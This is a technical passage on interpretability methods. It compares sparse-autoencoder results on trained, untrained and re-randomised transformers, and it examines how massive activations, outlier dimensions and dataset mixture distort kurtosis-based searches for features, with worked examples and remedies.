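Undertrained SAEs do not seem to explain the result. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment with a billion tokens on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M and saw similar behaviour. They ran five random seeds only on Pythia-70M. Compute time may be one reason, since each version of Pythia-6.9B took about 70 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with one hour for Pythia-70M.

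### Latents tied to a single token

Although the average scores were similar, the latents themselves differed. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate a latent most strongly and calculated the share $q_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t .$$

It is zero if all the activation falls on one token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. The appendix values all lie between 0 and 1, apparently on a normalised scale, so they are useful mainly for comparing latents.

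Entropy rises from layer to layer in the trained network but stays low throughout the three untrained and re-randomised networks. Of the 48 latents listed for those three, 45 have an entropy below 0.2, compared with only 6 of the trained network's 16. All 6 come from layers 0 to 12.

Two latents illustrate the difference between the step-0 model and the trained network. One, from layer 28 of the step-0 model, responds to the token "old" in "44-year-old", but also in "Bartholdy" and "Euromold". Its entropy is zero and its score is 0.97, although its explanation describes a word for age. The other, from layer 20 of the trained network, responds to parts of many surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Its entropy is 0.64 and its score is 0.90.

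High entropy alone does not show that a latent is abstract, because a latent that responds to many tokens may represent a general concept or nothing recognisable. In layers 16 to 28, the trained network and the noise control both have a mean entropy of 0.52, but their mean scores are 0.79 and 0.47 respectively. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against score for individual latents and found that only the trained network had latents with high values of both. An analyst therefore needs the joint distribution, because neither average separates the trained network from every control.

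Low entropy does not rule out learned computation either. A latent in layer 8 of the trained network activates on the word "you" and has an entropy of 0.06. In four of its five displayed examples, "you" follows an opening such as "In addition," or "Fortunately,". If the latent does not activate on "you" elsewhere, it depends on context despite responding to a single token. Entropy also counts "black" and "Black" as different tokens, so a latent that activates on one word can look more general than it is.

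### Two earlier comparisons that favoured training

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had already trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. The others responded to what seemed like arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not explain them convincingly. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the token distribution alone. According to Heap and colleagues, explanation scores in that study also separated the trained and random models effectively.

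The latents that respond to parts of LaTeX or code could plausibly come from the architecture. An untrained attention head averages over most of the context, so its output summarises which tokens came before, and these differ between LaTeX and ordinary prose. An untrained transformer can therefore contain directions that depend on context.

The second comparison, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), is between SAEs on trained and randomly weighted transformers that process records of board games. According to Heap and colleagues' summary, SAEs on the trained transformers were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from chess games.

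### Model size, type of data and scoring method

Heap and colleagues attribute the difference from the one-layer study partly to model size. Their randomised models also scored relatively low at 70 million parameters, and the gap between randomised and trained models narrowed at larger sizes. They suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to explain.

The paper's own checks count against the number of latents as an explanation, even though it grew with the model. The SAE for Pythia-70M has fewer latents than the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while the one for Pythia-6.9B has about five times as many latents as vocabulary tokens. But on Pythia-160M, varying the number of latents from about 12,000 to 98,000, or from a quarter of the vocabulary size to twice that size, had little effect on the metrics. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only 4,096 latents had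 explanation scores similar to those of the standard one.

The width of the residual stream may matter more. Random vectors overlap less in 4,096 dimensions than in 512, so a direction can isolate one token more cleanly. The peak excess kurtosis along a token's own direction rises from about 126 at width 512 to about 1,020 at width 4,096, according to the formula given earlier for random embeddings. Training SAEs on random lookup tables of both widths, without any transformer, would test whether greater width alone raises the scores.

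The two studies also differ in more than size. Bricken and colleagues studied the hidden layer of the network's MLP, whereas Heap and colleagues studied the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward directly. Bricken and colleagues also trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations instead of 100 million. The fuzzing score dates from 2024, so the earlier study must have used a different score. We can't tell from the published results which of these differences mattered.

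Heap and colleagues attribute the board-game result to the data. A sparse latent can match a concept such as "serendipitous" because the concept is rare in language. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, so sparsity alone does not lead an SAE to learn them.

Another possible reason is that the current token reveals less in chess than in language. Whether a knight stands on a particular square depends on the whole game so far, but a token in the game record describes at most one move, so a token lookup table contains little information about the board position. In language, the current token is often enough to justify a plausible explanation of a feature. If this difference is what matters, language tests based on properties that the current token does not reveal, such as whether a quotation is still open, should also favour trained networks.

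Much of the disagreement between Bricken and colleagues and Heap and colleagues seems to come from the scoring method. Both groups found many single-token latents in random networks and richer latents in trained networks. They disagree about whether an average score shows this difference. An average can hide it whenever single-token latents score highly.

### Whether a single-token latent deserves a high score

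Some SAE researchers reply that the experiments reveal nothing wrong with SAEs or with the score. If a latent responds only to the word "vegetables", then "active on the word 'vegetables'" is a simple and correct explanation of it. A language model can easily use that explanation to predict the latent's activity, so the latent should score highly in any network.

The reply is right about what the score measures, but it does not justify the inference that Heap and colleagues object to, from a high average score to the discovery of learned computation. They do not claim that SAEs fail to capture learned features. If correct explanations of single-token latents deserve high scores, an SAE that has found nothing else can still have a high average.

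Some explanations that look wrong also scored highly. One latent in a re-randomised network has the explanation "Polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.95, but in all its displayed examples it activates on the fragment "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Another has an explanation about the token "ol" and a score of 0.93, but its examples include "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". A third has an explanation about "rise" and "lock" and a score of 0.91, but in its examples it activates on "times".

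The explaining model may have seen examples other than those displayed, but all three latents have entropies below 0.1, so few of their activations can fall on other tokens. One possible cause is that the scoring model judges several passages together. It could then identify the correct passages from marks that repeatedly fall on the same fragment, without using the explanation. Scoring the same passages with an unrelated latent's explanation would test this.

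Some latents that track a token's position in the text could arise without learning, though defenders also cite such latents as something an untrained transformer would not produce. Models such as GPT-2 add a separate vector for each position, and these vectors differ from one another even before training. Pythia has no such vectors, but an untrained head that attends evenly to earlier tokens still has larger outputs at the first few positions, as the previous section showed. This difference could produce a latent for early positions.

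### Freezing part of the autoencoder

A different control leaves the network trained and prevents part of the SAE from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, while the encoder learns when each latent should be active.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
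- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so each latent responds to a random projection of the activations. Only its threshold and its decoder direction can learn.

They trained these SAEs and ordinary ones on 500 million tokens of web text. Most experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and some used a later layer or Llama 3 8B.

In the headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing.

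Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing, so the frozen decoder kept about 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance and the soft-frozen decoder about 72%. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests with three seeds per SAE. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds, the non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs perform equally well.

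The causal editing test replaces some latents for one word with those for another. For example, an edit may be meant to make the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, because it fails completely at the first and succeeds completely at the second. In layer 19 of Gemma, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama, a baseline that reconstructed none of the variance still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Similar scores in these two layers are therefore weak evidence about the baselines. The comparison is more informative in layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained SAE scored 0.72.

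### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder cannot learn real features. The chance that any of its random directions starts within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. That calculation sets a strict standard for alignment. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

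where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the decoder direction can have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

An experiment with stricter limits shows how much this freedom matters. The table gives results from layer 12 of Gemma for BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK rule across a batch of positions. The last row gives results for the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions.

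| Minimum similarity to the start | Size of the learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | Unlimited | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | Up to 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | Up to 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | Up to 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Fully freezing the decoder, rather than soft-freezing it, reduces reconstruction quality more than all the earlier restrictions combined, and it has by far the largest effect on causal editing. An SAE with a soft-frozen decoder is therefore better understood as partly trained than as random. Sparse probing scores hardly change from row to row, which supports the claim that sparse probing is a poor test of learned decoder directions.

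The encoder also matters, because interpretability scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. They suggest that the encoder learns to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but do not claim to have confirmed it.

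### What the two kinds of control test

Untrained networks and frozen SAEs answer different questions, and neither can replace the other.

| Control | What a score close to the original means | What a lower score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained or re-randomised network | The score does not require learned network weights | Whether the difference comes from useful computation or a side effect of training |
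| Trained network with fresh noise | The score does not require consistent token vectors | Which property of the text matters |
| SAE with a frozen decoder | The score does not require learned decoder directions | Whether the learned directions match the network's own features |
| SAE with a frozen encoder | The score does not require learned activation patterns | Whether the learned patterns reflect computation or just token identity |

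Experiments with frozen SAEs cannot test whether the network's training mattered, because the input always comes from the trained network. Using an untrained network tests that, but doesn't measure how much the SAE contributes, because the SAE learns freely in every version. Training frozen SAEs on an untrained network as well would complete the comparison. If that combination also scored well, the score would depend mainly on the text and the evaluation method.

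Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, which neither control provides. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. When all features were equally common, three SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When the frequencies varied widely, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

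A kurtosis search would have little signal to detect in this example, even though the features are real and one type of SAE can find nearly all of them. When the features are equally common, each one supplies only about 3% of the variance along its own direction. By the formula for sums of independent parts, the excess kurtosis along that direction is roughly 0.3, compared with 0.15 along a random direction.

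### What these results imply for direction kurtosis

No published study appears to compare direction kurtosis layer by layer in trained and randomised transformers. The closest studies, by Zhou and Bordelon, Ji and colleagues, and Avrahamy and colleagues, concern the coordinate and vocabulary kurtosis discussed earlier. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that coordinate kurtosis grows with model size in conventionally trained transformers, and that changing both the attention function and the optimiser removes the outlier activations. It compares training methods, so it provides no untrained baseline.

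To fill the gap, an analyst has to project the original activations onto the decoder directions and calculate the kurtosis of those projections, not of the SAE latents. With 32 active latents out of 262,144, the average latent for Pythia-6.9B is active at one position in 8,192. If all latents are in use, the on-off formula gives an average excess kurtosis of at least about 8,000. The SAE's architecture sets this value, so it would be just as high for the noise control, whose latents nobody can explain.

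Frozen decoders show how far the two measures can diverge. A trained encoder selects the patterns that the latents respond to, but the decoder directions are random and should have no more kurtosis than other random directions. With a soft-frozen decoder, a learned component of 0.6 supplies 36% of the variance along a decoder direction if all directions have equal variance. The direction would then keep about 13% of the feature's excess kurtosis.

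In the entropy results, single-token latents persist up to layer 28 of the untrained and re-randomised networks, so single-token directions with high kurtosis probably persist there too. In the trained network, the later latents spread over more tokens, which tends to make them active more often and lowers their kurtosis. A direct comparison could therefore find that the highest kurtosis of any direction in a late layer is lower after training than before, even though the trained layer contains more learned structure.

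*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a formal way to run such a comparison. The name refers to a brain-imaging demonstration in which a careless analysis found activity in a dead salmon. The method applies the complete interpretability analysis to $B$ randomised networks and calculates the same statistic $T$ for each. For kurtosis, $T$ could be the highest held-out value in a layer. The p-value is

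$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks with } T \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}.$$

With a single randomised network, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 networks. Based on the GPU times Heap and colleagues report, training one SAE per studied layer on each of 19 randomised networks would take about 19 GPU-hours for Pythia-70M and 1,330 for Pythia-6.9B.

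*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* claims that no such artifacts can remain when the randomisation replaces all the weights. For kurtosis, this is true only of artifacts that also occur in untrained networks, and massive activations do not. A trained network could therefore have higher kurtosis than all 19 randomised ones because of a few extreme values, without having any interpretable heavy-tailed directions.

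## Removing massive activations and outlier dimensions

Massive activations appear only during training, so untrained controls do not reveal them. The analyst has to find them in the trained network, remove them from the data and repeat the search.

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) measured how outlier features grow. They calculated each coordinate's root-mean-square value over many inputs, then took the kurtosis of these values across coordinates. In transformers with 768 coordinates, the peak during training was more than 10,000 times the value at initialisation with any of the usual normalisation layers. Their formula only ranges from 1 to the number of coordinates, so to get a ratio this large they must have plotted the amount above 1. The measure also rises as Pythia models train. It is a form of coordinate kurtosis,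 but a single extreme coordinate can raise direction kurtosis too.

### Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks

Three phenomena often appear together, and papers sometimes use their names loosely.

| Phenomenon | What is unusually large | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activation | One coordinate at one token position | Very few positions, usually the first token and some delimiters |
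| Outlier dimension | One coordinate | Many or most positions |
| Attention sink | The attention that other tokens pay to one token | Often the first token, in many attention heads |

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, a layer has about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. These lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2.

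The positions of massive activations differ between models. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them. In Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

Sun, Chen and colleagues used an earlier definition of outlier dimensions, which requires a magnitude above 6 at more than 6% of tokens in more than a quarter of the layers. They found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

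Massive activations remain common in newer models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, report that 20 of 24 recent open models have activations that meet the 2024 definition. The largest activation in each model ranges from about 120 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to about 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B.

This survey gives some idea of how far the problem affects the three models Liu and Han analysed. GPT-2 is known to have massive activations at the first token. The survey lists Gemma 2 2B as meeting the definition, but its largest listed value is only about 59 times the median in the same vector, perhaps because a different position met the threshold. Qwen 3.5 2B was not in the survey, but the 0.8B and 9B models from the same family do not meet the definition.

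An activation that does not meet the definition of a massive activation can still distort kurtosis, because kurtosis depends on how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean. The largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B is 7,968, but it does not meet the definition because it is only about 570 times the median.

### How training produces a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B it works as follows:

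1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. These maps turn the token's vector towards a particular trigger direction $s$.
2. An early feed-forward block amplifies vectors that point along $s$. For an affected coordinate, its output is approximately $\lambda (s \cdot \tilde h)^2$, where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input and $\lambda$ is a very large number. A projection ten times larger therefore gives an output 100 times larger.
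3. Residual addition carries the result through the middle layers, whose own outputs in these coordinates are hundreds of times smaller.
4. A block near the end adds values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancels the spike.

The affected coordinates have nearly the same trigger direction, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines develop massive activations in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

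The amplifier depends on nearly parallel rows in two of the block's weight matrices and on unusually large entries in a third. Re-randomising the weights destroys this alignment, so a re-randomised model is no better than a step-0 model as a control for massive activations.

Normalisation links the spikes to attention sinks. Each block divides its input vector by the vector's norm, which is dominated by any spike. First tokens and delimiters with spikes therefore all become nearly the same sparse vector. Attention heads can learn to attend to this vector when nothing else in the context is useful.

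*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces the spike to one early layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. There the normalisation step amplifies the first token more than the others, and the feed-forward block produces most of the remaining increase. After that layer, the token's vector keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and layers. This account does not fit every model, since Chen and colleagues observed a sudden jump in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS but more gradual growth in Qwen3.5 and Gemma.

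### Whether networks need them

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the importance of massive activations by changing them in a running model. Setting the four values in LLaMA2-7B to zero reduced its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their average values left accuracy unchanged. The model therefore depends on these values being present, but their small variations between texts have no measurable effect on accuracy.

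Other architectures can work without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
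| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention with an input-dependent gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third designs have many attention sinks but much smaller spikes, while the last has much larger spikes and few sinks. Perplexity hardly changes. Neither phenomenon requires the other, so a model with attention sinks may not have massive activations, and removing the large values may not remove everything unusual about the first token.

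Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that networks do need these outliers. Vemula gave small language models a separate, protected stream for their output and found that an outlier formed there too, concentrated on the first token. But the outlier coordinate's average magnitude was only 7 times that of the median coordinate, so this may be weak evidence about values thousands of times the median. In the same experiments, normalising the queries and keys in attention reduced that ratio from 28 to 7 at a similar loss.

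For kurtosis, this dispute matters less than the fact that the values are constant. A direction that detects them distinguishes first tokens from other tokens and carries almost no other information about the text.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates and reads contexts of 1,024 tokens. Every coordinate follows a standard Gaussian, except that one coordinate equals 1,000 at the first token of each context. This spike occurs at a fraction $p = 1/1{,}024$ of positions. It is about 1,480 times the median magnitude, so it meets the definition of a massive activation.

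Along the spiking coordinate, the spike supplies 99.9% of the variance, so the on-off formula applies almost exactly and gives an excess kurtosis of about $1{,}025 - 6 = 1{,}019$. The Gaussian background lowers this only to about 1,017. This value depends almost entirely on context length. For the same network, it would be about 250 with contexts of 256 tokens and about 4,090 with contexts of 4,096 tokens.

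**Along a random direction.** A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has an overlap of $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ with any one coordinate. The spike's projection is therefore $1{,}000/64 \approx 15.6$, while the background still has variance 1. The spike contributes a variance of $p(1-p) \times 15.6^2 \approx 0.238$, which is a share of $0.238/1.238 \approx 0.192$. By the formula for sums of independent parts,

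$$\kappa \approx 0.192^2 \times 1{,}019 \approx 38.$$

Random directions vary widely around this value, because 1/64 is only the root-mean-square overlap. About half have an excess kurtosis below 10, and one in 20 has one above 230. If the spike were 10,000 standard deviations high, close to its height in LLaMA2-7B, a direction with an overlap of 1/64 would have an excess kurtosis of about 940, and random directions would be almost useless as a baseline.

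Row normalisation divides each token's vector by its length. An ordinary vector in this example has a length of about 64, so the background's standard deviation shrinks to about 1/64. The first token's vector has a length of $\sqrt{1{,}000^2 + 4{,}095} \approx 1{,}002$, so its spike becomes 0.998.

Along a random direction with an overlap of 1/64, the spike is now about 0.016, no larger than an ordinary fluctuation. The excess kurtosis is therefore close to zero.

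Along the spiking coordinate, however, a value of 0.998 is still $0.998 \times 64 \approx 63.9$ standard deviations of the background. The spike contributes about 3.98 units of variance and the background contributes 1, so the spike's share of the total is 0.80. The excess kurtosis is therefore $0.80^2 \times 1{,}019$, or about 650. A search for high kurtosis can still find this direction even though the random baseline looks Gaussian.

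Row normalisation removes the first token's extreme length but keeps its unusual direction. The first tokens then behave like a single token that has a frequency of one in 1,024 in a lookup table. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, the same calculation gives about 190.

The frequency in the example is realistic for the ICA study. Liu and Han cut documents to at most 1,024 tokens and sampled positions uniformly, so a sample of a million positions should contain at least about 980 first tokens. Their annotation scheme has a category for components that respond mainly to token position, which would include a first-token direction.

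### Outlier dimensions and token frequency

Outlier dimensions are large at many positions, so they affect kurtosis differently from massive activations. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied two in BERT and two in RoBERTa. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its normalisation parameters were unusually large across layers and removing it did much more damage than removing other dimensions. Disabling both outlier dimensions in BERT, which amounts to 48 parameters out of 110 million, reduced accuracy on a language-inference task from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random dimensions had no effect.

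They then correlated the magnitude of these coordinates with how often each input token occurs in text similar to BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random coordinates, even when they excluded BERT's special start and separator tokens. In one of the two BERT dimensions, the correlation peaked in the middle layers, where removal also did the most damage. In the other, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but removal harmed word prediction most in the late ones.

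This evidence does not establish the title's claim that frequency drives the outliers, because the experiments show only a correlation. Puccetti and colleagues also found outlier dimensions in a vision transformer, which has no vocabulary, so uneven token frequencies cannot explain every outlier dimension. Removing two of the vision transformer's outlier dimensions lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%.

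A coordinate that tracks token frequency need not have high direction kurtosis. Under Zipf's law with 50,000 tokens, a coordinate proportional to frequency has an excess kurtosis of about 3.7, and one proportional to the logarithm of frequency has about −1.2, because the logarithm is spread almost evenly over token positions. A constant offset does not change the kurtosis. Outlier dimensions are a greater problem for coordinate kurtosis and for methods that rank directions by variance. They can also dominate random projections. In 4,096 dimensions, a coordinate with 64 times the standard deviation of the others accounts for half the variance along a typical random direction.

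Outlier dimensions have a clearer function in the last layer. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They defined an outlier dimension as one whose median magnitude over 50,000 text fragments is in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions.

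Pythia-12B has 36 outlier dimensions among its 5,120 coordinates. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3% and made its predictions more varied. Setting the other 5,084 coordinates to zero instead lowered accuracy to 4.7%, and the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 text fragments. The outlier dimensions add a nearly constant amount to the scores of common words, which the other coordinates have to outweigh when a rarer word fits better.

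Five of the eight models showed this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma 2 9B, removing the outlier dimensions barely changed accuracy. In StableLM 2 12B, removing them reduced accuracy, but the dimensions had no clear link to common words.

BERT, by contrast, predicted common words more often after its outlier dimensions were removed. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the type of model or the way each study identified outliers. The studies also measured different correlations, as Puccetti and colleagues used the frequency of the input token and Macocco and colleagues used that of the predicted token.

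These dimensions also develop during training. Pythia-12B had one at step 500 and 38 at step 4,000. Such a direction is absent from an untrained network, and removing it harms the model, but it still doesn't represent a property of the particular text, which is what interpretability studies usually look for. Replacing its values with their average instead of zero would show whether the model needs the variation or only the constant, as it did for massive activations.

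### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how each remedy would change the worked example. The random direction has an overlap of 1/64 with the spike.

| Remedy | Kurtosis along the spiking coordinate | Kurtosis along the random direction | What it may delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,017 | 38 | Nothing |
| Dropping the affected positions | 0 | 0 | Features specific to text openings, sentence ends or paragraph breaks |
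| Masking the coordinate | Undefined, since no variance remains | 0 | The part of any feature that uses this coordinate |
| Clipping at 10 background standard deviations | 8 | 0 | The height of other large values |
| Row normalisation | 650 | 0 | Information in the length of the vector |
| Robust whitening | 1,017 | 38 | Nothing |

**Dropping positions** is the most direct remedy when only the first token has massive activations, as in GPT-2. The analyst runs the full text through the network and then deletes the first token's activation. Deleting the token from the text instead would put another token first, and that token would almost certainly have a massive activation. Tests that feed a token to the network without its context can also produce a massive activation, because the token is then first.

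In other models, a list of token types is a poor guide to which positions to drop. In LLaMA2-7B only the first full stop or newline spikes, so dropping every full stop and newline would discard many ordinary positions. In Mixtral-8x7B the list would include "and" and "of". Plotting the vector lengths in each layer and dropping the positions clearly separate from the rest works better. The first position may need to be dropped even if its vector length is normal, because an attention sink can exist without a spike.

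**Masking coordinates** keeps every position. Masking two of 4,096 coordinates removes only 0.05% of the squared length of a feature spread evenly over all of them, but more if the feature is concentrated on those two. Masking should come before row normalisation, because otherwise the spike has already shrunk the rest of the vector almost to zero. Masking may also miss smaller spikes, such as the fifth-largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, which is about 157, nearly 800 times the median, but does not meet the definition of a massive activation.

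**Clipping** limits each coordinate to a chosen range, and the result depends on how the analyst sets that range. In the worked example, the spike raises the coordinate's standard deviation from 1 to about 31. Clipping at ten times that value would leave a spike of about 310 and an excess kurtosis near 1,000. The limit should therefore be based on a robust measure of spread, such as the median absolute deviation.

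Clipping individual coordinates does little harm to a feature whose large projection is the sum of many moderate values, but clipping the projections themselves would damage it. For example, the scores of the "after" component in GPT-2 Small reach about 22.6 standard deviations, and clipping them at 10 would reduce their excess kurtosis from 298 to roughly 40.

**Row normalisation** makes ICA easier to run but does not remove the sink direction. Liu and Han compared raw and normalised activations in the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. They counted a layer as converged if every component stopped changing direction before the iteration limit.

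| Token positions | Converged layers, raw | Converged layers, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 |

A looser rule, which requires only 95% of components to settle, raised the million-position figures to 6 and 10 layers. The paper's headline increase of 400%, from 2 layers to 10, therefore combines the effects of normalisation and the looser rule. Normalisation alone raised the number from 2 to 8. The lack of improvement at 100,000 positions has no obvious explanation.

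Convergence is also weak evidence that the components are real. ICA on normalised activations converged in the most layers when it used only 1,000 positions, far too few for a search in 768 dimensions. ICA can also converge on a sink direction. Running it on raw activations without the first tokens would show how much of the improvement comes from removing massive activations and how much from equalising the lengths of the remaining activation vectors.

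**Robust whitening** limits the influence of extreme vectors on the estimated mean and covariance, for example by using only the retained positions. Like any invertible linear transformation, it does not change the kurtosis of any heavy-tailed direction. In the worked example, the spike would be 1,000 standard deviations high after robust whitening and about 32 after ordinary whitening. Random directions would therefore look Gaussian after ordinary whitening, but many would remain heavy-tailed after robust whitening. FastICA also assumes that every direction has unit variance, which would not be true along the spike after robust whitening. Robust whitening therefore works best after the affected positions have been dropped or clipped.

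Dropping the affected positions before row normalisation is the safest choice for most analyses of direction kurtosis. This removes the sink's direction as well as its length, and the number of dropped positions is easy to report. Masking is preferable when the study is about those positions.

### Checking that a remedy worked

Random directions with near-zero kurtosis are not enough evidence, because row normalisation produces them while leaving a sink direction with an excess kurtosis of 650. More specific checks are:

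1. For each direction, calculate how much of the sum of fourth powers comes from first tokens and other suspect positions. In the row-normalised example, the first tokens supply more than 99.9% of it.
2. Place unrelated tokens at the start of the same passages. If the projection at the first position hardly changes, the direction responds to position and not to the word.
3. Run the whole search again on the cleaned activations. Recalculating the kurtosis of the old directions would miss any new ones that the outliers had hidden.
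4. Choose a few moderately common words before cleaning and find the direction that best separates each one from the other tokens. If the kurtosis along these directions also collapses, the remedy has removed ordinary features along with the outliers.

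## Rare contexts and the composition of the dataset

Dropping massive activations removes extreme values that carry almost no information about the text, but the text can also produce heavy tails. The kurtosis of a direction therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network. For example, a direction that separates source code from prose can have high kurtosis when code makes up 1% of the corpus, but negative excess kurtosis in the same network when code makes up half of it.

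Testing on held-out documents does not remove the dependence on the dataset's mixture of text, because the held-out half contains the same mixture. The analyst has to change the mixture to measure this dependence.

### A domain with a different mean

Suppose that projections onto a direction have a standard deviation of 1 in most of a corpus. A share $q$ of the token positions comes from another domain, where the mean is higher by $\delta$ and the standard deviation is the same. If the projections are Gaussian within each domain, each one is the sum of Gaussian noise and an on-off feature of height $\delta$. The formula for sums of independent parts then gives

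$$\kappa = \frac{\delta^4\, q(1-q)\,[1 - 6q(1-q)]}{[1 + q(1-q)\,\delta^2]^2}.$$

With $\delta = 10$ and $q = 1\%$, the numerator is 10,000 × 0.0099 × 0.94, or about 93. The denominator is $1.99^2$, or about 4, so the excess kurtosis is about 24. The next table varies only the domain's share of the corpus. The next subsection explains the table's last column, which is for a domain with a different spread.

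| Share of positions | Mean shifted by 10 standard deviations | Five times the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.8 | 2.6 |
| 21% | 0 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 13 |
| 1% | 24 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

For a rare domain, the excess kurtosis peaks at roughly $\delta^2/4$ when $q$ is near $1/\delta^2$. A larger shift therefore makes the peak higher and moves it to a smaller share of the text.

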